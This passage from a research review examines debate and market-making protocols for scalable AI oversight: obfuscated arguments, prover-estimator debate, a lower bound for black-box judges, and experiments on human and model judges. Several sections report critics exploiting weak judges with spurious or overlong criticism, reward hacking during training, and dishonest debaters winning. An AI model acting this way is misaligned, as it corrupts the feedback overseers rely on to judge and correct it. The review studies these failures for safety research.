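If a protocol without forecasts can handle the same problems, the forecasts were not what made those problems tractable. Both protocols need true claims to have stable arguments, but sampling requires less from the second player. The estimator has to produce a distribution over every pattern of answers and know roughly what the prover knows. Bob, the second player in the sampling protocol, has to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know the subject.

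*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) provides further evidence from a setting with no second player. It has a single untrusted prover and a verifier that can consult human judgment only a few times. One example is a long legal contract in which a person would otherwise have to check every passage. Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the human answers never changes the result. For such computations, the verifier can check a few of the answers, and the prover has to prove that it processed the rest correctly. If the result can survive errors in up to a fraction ε of the answers, their most efficient protocol consults people about 1/ε times.

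Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, with equal weights on all the answers. Wrong answers can overturn the two-thirds majority only if they make up at least about a sixth of all the answers, so checking a paper chosen uniformly at random has a one-in-six chance of catching a lie. Bob has a better chance, one in four, because he ignores the papers that Alice says do not support her. Another difference is that Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation in advance, whereas Alice can invent her subclaims as the debate proceeds.

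Forecasting changes how false arguments lose. When Alice presents a conjunctive argument with too many subclaims, the sampling protocol's rules reject it whether or not it is true. Prover-estimator debate lets the prover make such an argument but gives it almost no reward if the conclusion is false. This approach may suit real debates better, where nobody has a formula for how the conclusion depends on the evidence and Bob couldn't calculate his weights. But it doesn't help a true argument of the same form.

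### The lower bound and conjunctive arguments

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that the players can ask the judge questions but know nothing about how the judge arrives at the answers. This holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, and together they can see the whole argument and choose each question in light of earlier answers. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the claims at the bottom are different, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8ρ^*d* judgments.

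A checker that asks *m* questions has to spread them over the claims at the bottom. The proof shows by averaging that some set of these claims would reverse the conclusion if their answers changed, and that the checker asks about this set with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. So if those answers change, the checker usually still gets the same answers to its questions.

In a conjunctive argument, the sensitivity at each level is *q*, the number of subclaims each claim splits into, so ρ^*d* is *q*^*d*, the size of the whole argument. An argument of 1,024 steps can split into 1,024 subclaims at one level, four at each of five levels, or two at each of ten levels, and ρ^*d* is 1,024 however the steps are arranged. A checker must look at about 820 of the steps to be right 90% of the time.

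A limit on sensitivity doesn't exclude every conjunctive argument. An argument with four subclaims that must all hold has a sensitivity of 4, the same as the two-thirds majority, so Alice can present a long proof in narrow levels without exceeding the limit, but she can't save the judge any work by doing so. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded informally that a judge can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. The lower bound makes that conclusion precise for black-box judges.

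The bound limits what the judge's answers can establish, which may be less than what a model knows. Its proof compares two situations that differ only in the answers to questions nobody asked. For the 617-digit number, arithmetic rules out the second situation, and the fast test shows that a factor exists without checking any interval. A forecaster can therefore be right about a conjunctive argument without checking most of it. But a judge who can only ask about individual steps can't confirm the forecast and needs another reason to trust it, such as the forecaster's record on similar questions.

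Knowing more about the judge could get around the bound. Chen and colleagues show that if a low-degree polynomial (a formula with strong algebraic regularities) describes all the answers, the verifier needs to consult the source of the answers only once, even if the argument is not robust. Anyone can convert a database into this form, but human judgment has no known formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods could be adapted to human judgment, since this would essentially require reading the code that implements it.

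### The dispute over completeness

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case sketch, asked why and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments should threaten only completeness, though the result would then still be new to most people who had heard of the problem. Or she might think that the theorem's estimators, though small in theory, were too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, and wrote, "I don't think this protocol solves the examples given in the original post".

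Barnes's original examples showed the need for a way to tell an honest conjunctive argument, such as the proof that the fast test is reliable, from an obfuscated one, such as the claim that every interval is empty. Prover-estimator debate stops the claim about the intervals from winning, but it doesn't help the proof, which one bad step would also ruin. When another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes named proofs and other conjunctive arguments. She was using the first definition of stability, which required the conclusion's error to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, but given the lower bound, this doesn't help conjunctive arguments.

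Irving agreed with her assessment. According to the post, the theorem leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. One of Barnes's two sources of hope was that the problem might be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest side in her physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she found it easy to think of counterexamples, and cited Christiano's case of a model that learns to translate a language without any example translations. Such a model might assign high probability to a translation without having a compact argument for it.

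Pfau proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters can see the book, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof other than the book's, so checking the mathematics would not settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

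Barnes also hoped for a protocol that recognises when the debaters could have found a flaw if there was one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so their failure to object to a proof is some evidence that it is correct. Nobody knows how to find factors, so a debater's failure to object to a claim about the intervals is no evidence for that claim. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had already explored a way to test whether a debater could have known its subclaims. The second debater challenges the first to solve related problems, which it has secretly constructed from known answers. With factoring, it could multiply two large primes and ask which interval contains the smaller one. If the first debater can't say, that shows it could not have known its original subclaims either. The post predicts that the idea will work for some kinds of problem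 and fail for others.

### True arguments that lose

A protocol that rejects unstable true arguments resembles market making with a dismissive judge, who ignores any argument too long to check. In both cases, a model can identify a true claim and present a correct argument for it without changing the result.

The size of the effect depends on the rewards. Suppose all 1,000 steps of an argument are true and the prover knows it. If the estimator accepts the conclusion, the prover earns the opening reward *w*. The estimator can instead deny the conclusion by forecasting that exactly one step is false and giving each step a 0.999 probability of being true. These forecasts are consistent, so the prover earns nothing until the judge confirms one step, and then it earns 0.001. If *w* is 0.01, the estimator loses 0.01 by accepting the true conclusion and 0.001 by denying it. With the majority of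 66 papers in 99, the estimator would lose 0.26 by denying the conclusion, so it does better to accept.

If developers set *w* below 0.001, the estimator would have no reason to deny the true argument. But an honest prover would then receive less than 0.001 per debate, and training would need a great many debates to distinguish that from a dishonest prover's average of zero. Barnes described the same trade-off when she wrote that what matters is how quickly a debate yields evidence about which side is dishonest. For the same reason, ten checks of a 1,000-step argument in market making separated the forecasts for true and false claims by only 0.005.

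In market making, a forecaster can predict a misled judge perfectly and receive a low penalty, so developers can't detect the failure from the penalty. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the prover's average reward drops when it lacks stable arguments. Developers can then see that the method isn't working on those questions, but they can't tell from the low reward which of the losing claims were true.

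## What experiments show about judges and markets

A market-making forecaster can be no more truthful than the judge it predicts, so market making needs judges whose final beliefs tend toward the truth. Tests of market making have so far involved no training, and most evidence about judges comes from debate experiments, where debate moved some judges toward the truth and others away from it. None of these experiments deliberately used obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find.

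### Market making with untrained models

Holmes (2024) built an early version as a course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, in which open-weight language models played the forecaster and the arguer in a notebook. The models could follow the procedure, but the notebook left out the reinforcement learning, and Holmes wrote that it "falls short of evaluating the effectiveness of the proposal".

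Gho and colleagues ran a larger test in November 2025 with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The same model played both forecaster and arguer. The forecaster gave a claim, its reasons and a probability, and the arguer wrote one sentence meant to move that probability. In one sample, the question was whether it was morally wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The forecaster started at 0, and the arguer had to support or attack that figure. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

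The five task sets covered common misconceptions, dilemmas from online advice forums, common sense, everyday morality and justice. For each set, Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and final forecasts. The table gives the change in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | Common sense | Everyday morality | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
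| Qwen 8B | 13.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 7.7 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama 70B | 17.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

Qwen 8B gained 14 points on average, the most of any model, while gpt-oss-20b lost about one. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and task set. Mid-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues attribute this partly to larger models having less room to improve. The extra attempts may also explain some of the gains, because the baseline was a single first answer rather than the same number of revisions without an arguer.

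Hubinger's forecaster predicts someone else's final belief and learns from its errors. Gho and colleagues trained neither role and used no judge. The last forecast was the model's own answer, which they marked against an answer key. Their results suggest that many models answer better after a copy of themselves has argued with them. The experiment didn't test whether a judge's beliefs would settle near the truth on questions the judge can't answer.

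The experiment doesn't address deception either. The instructions told the arguer not to make up information, and Gho and colleagues list deceptive arguing as unexplored. Each argument was also a single sentence, which is too short to hold a thousand steps with one false step among them. The stopping rule was loose too, since forecasts of 0.42, 0.5 and 0.58 would count as settled even though they fall on both sides of even odds.

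### What people and models believed after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what judges believed before and after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over which of two statements was true. The statements were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Each debater had an assigned side and three turns of at most 100 words.

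Five experiments included 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the wider topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Among people who read a debate and then judged the same pair of statements again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among people who read only one model's case for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the two groups started ten points apart, the gap of about nine points in their final accuracy is a more cautious measure of debate's advantage than the gap in their gains.

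These judges were still wrong 42% of the time, so a market-making forecaster that correctly predicted every verdict would have endorsed the false statement just as often. Forecasting a group's verdict would have worked better, because votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. In a pooled sample, individual judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments.

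Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models still finished far ahead of the people, probably because they had learned the facts in training. Debate could therefore do little to improve their judgments and could make them worse.

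The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about the wider topic, to imitate people with mistaken views. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not significantly change accuracy for the other three large models. Judges given the false belief did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, the largest gain among these models, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues caution that the instructions may have confused the models, because judges had to both keep to a perspective and revise it for good reasons.

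Some of the judges then discussed the case in panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. Minority judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time, though the difference may be due to chance. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion made mixed panels of seven more accurate. Market making stops when beliefs stop changing, and in panels of identical models that could happen because the judges had conformed rather than because they had found the truth.

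The false arguments in this experiment were not obfuscated. Carro and colleagues describe the task as structurally simple, and difficult because the facts were unfamiliar rather than because the reasoning was long, so an opponent who knew the facts could point to the error. The human result is therefore evidence that people can be persuaded of the truth when someone can state the error.

### Judges who check claims

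Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that could see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The study compared this with a version in which only the strong model spoke. Its score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

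In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved that score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two pairings, which showed no benefit, judges verified much less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarize its disagreement as if it were testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their account of when debate helps as a hypothesis.

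An obfuscated argument would violate the second half of that condition even with a diligent judge. The critic may know that a solution is wrong but have nothing specific for the judge to verify. Elasky and colleagues did not test this case. Their critics could point to a particular input on which a program failed, or to a mismatch in a puzzle's grid.

Verification can also do harm when there is too little of it. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds. The debaters had a page-long description of the world, but the judge did not. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the description supported a particular assertion. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

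| Questions the judge could ask | Judge as large as the debaters (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure for up to five questions comes from 318 debates. The last row comes from only 39, so the true rate could still be several percent. For both judges, the dishonest debater's win rate was 7.5 percentage points higher with two questions than with none.

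The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from wrong answers by the model it consulted. In one debate, the judge asked whether the description stated that a penalty had been paid without dispute. The description recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the model answered "no", which discredited an honest debater who was essentially right. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had mentioned, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

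These debates contained no obfuscated arguments either, because the honest debater could find the relevant facts in the description. But they weaken an assumption behind the earlier calculations about 1,000-step arguments. Those calculations gave the judge ten error-free checks and, in the calibrated case, perfect judgment about how strongly a clean result supports an argument. A judge who gives too much weight to a few confirmed steps would trust the false argument more than the calibrated judge does.

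### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most of these experiments did not train their debaters, although the original proposal called for it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that such training made judges more accurate. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions with two options. Two experiments in 2026 instead trained a model both to write its own solutions to mathematics problems and to act as a critic, arguing that a solution was wrong. A separate model, kept fixed during training, decided whether to accept the solution.

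Wells and colleagues reported the first of these in July. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. With a weak judge, debate still produced better solutions than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on the correct answers. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. The published curves came from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic.

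Solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training only requires that correct solutions be rewarded more than incorrect ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. A correct solution is then three times as likely to be rewarded. A market-making forecaster trained on the same judge would give a correct solution a 30% chance of being accepted, and anyone who read that as the chance that the solution was correct would reject it. Developers could correct for this bias only if they had measured it on questions with known answers. Success in debate training therefore doesn't imply that forecasts of the judge's verdicts would be accurate estimates of whether solutions are correct.

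Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems and more capable models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with the smaller Flash Lite as judge, and used the correct answers only for evaluation. Without a critic, the model earned higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

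The stability probably matters more than the small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate through sheer length. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Such a critic couldn't expose a flaw that takes several pages to explain, even if it could find the flaw.

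In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would deploy only the model's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie as long as the solutions improve. They are less happy with the transcripts, in which the critic mixed specific objections with superficial attempts to sway the judge.

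A smaller experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most relevant to the dispute over forecasting. They trained the critic on fixed solutions in two ways, both with rewards based on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy.

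The first version resembles scoring forecasts against outcomes, while the second, like market making, depends on what the judge can be persuaded to believe. The same model could recognise wrong solutions but had trouble conveying that knowledge to the judge. This is the gap we would expect if the unpersuadable-judge objection is right, and it appeared on competition mathematics without deliberate obfuscation. The comparison is limited because the critic was rewarded for persuasion rather than forecasting, and more training may narrow the gap.

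Neither mathematics experiment shows how debate handles obfuscated arguments. Some of the wrong solutions may have contained errors that the critic could not find, but nobody reported how many. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge also ruled only on the final answer, which it could sometimes check by solving the problem itself. Flash Lite solved about two thirds of the problems on its own.

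Training has so far gone worse for prover-estimator debate, which was designed to address obfuscation. Guan and Hou used reading-comprehension questions and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the estimator directly on labels from a stronger model instead of through the game's rewards, which should have been easier, yet the 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a larger model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had the passage, and the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou built no test with hidden flaws, and their debates were too shallow for most cases in which obfuscation should arise. Their result shows that the models failed to learn the game on ordinary questions, but it doesn't test the theorem's main guarantee.

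### Whether the experiments could detect the problem

In a 2025 comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had discouraged detailed empirical work on the problem, and said his team hoped to run more studies with people and build datasets to probe for obfuscated arguments.

Barnes agreed and proposed a stricter standard. She wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and a protocol that very reliably gets the right answer. She argued that researchers who only want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need a large sample, so each example has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that this high standard had set her team's experiments apart from some later ones.

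An experiment needs fewer judgments to show that a protocol is nearly perfect than to detect a small improvement in accuracy. Distinguishing 58% accuracy from 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 600 judgments in each group. But if a protocol gets 29 independent questions right in a row, that is good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that it is right more than 90% of the time. The same evidence for 99% accuracy requires 299 correct answers in a row. Researchers who expect near-perfect results can therefore spend hours on each question, which long arguments require.

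However, a short run without failures proves little if few questions allow an obfuscated argument. If a dishonest debater could build one for 1 question in 100, a random set of 29 questions would include no such question about 75% of the time. The experiments that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 exposed the problem because debaters were looking for ways to win dishonestly on hard physics questions.

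The 2026 experiments are larger than most of those Irving had in mind. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by model judges, as well as those of 507 human participants. But Irving's complaint was only partly about sample size, and a larger sample can't show how judges respond to a kind of argument that none of them encounters. The human result also falls far short of Barnes's standard. Accuracy after the debate was 57.6%, which is significantly better than before it but far from reliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists the design of such studies as a research problem in its own right and recommends small trial experiments first.
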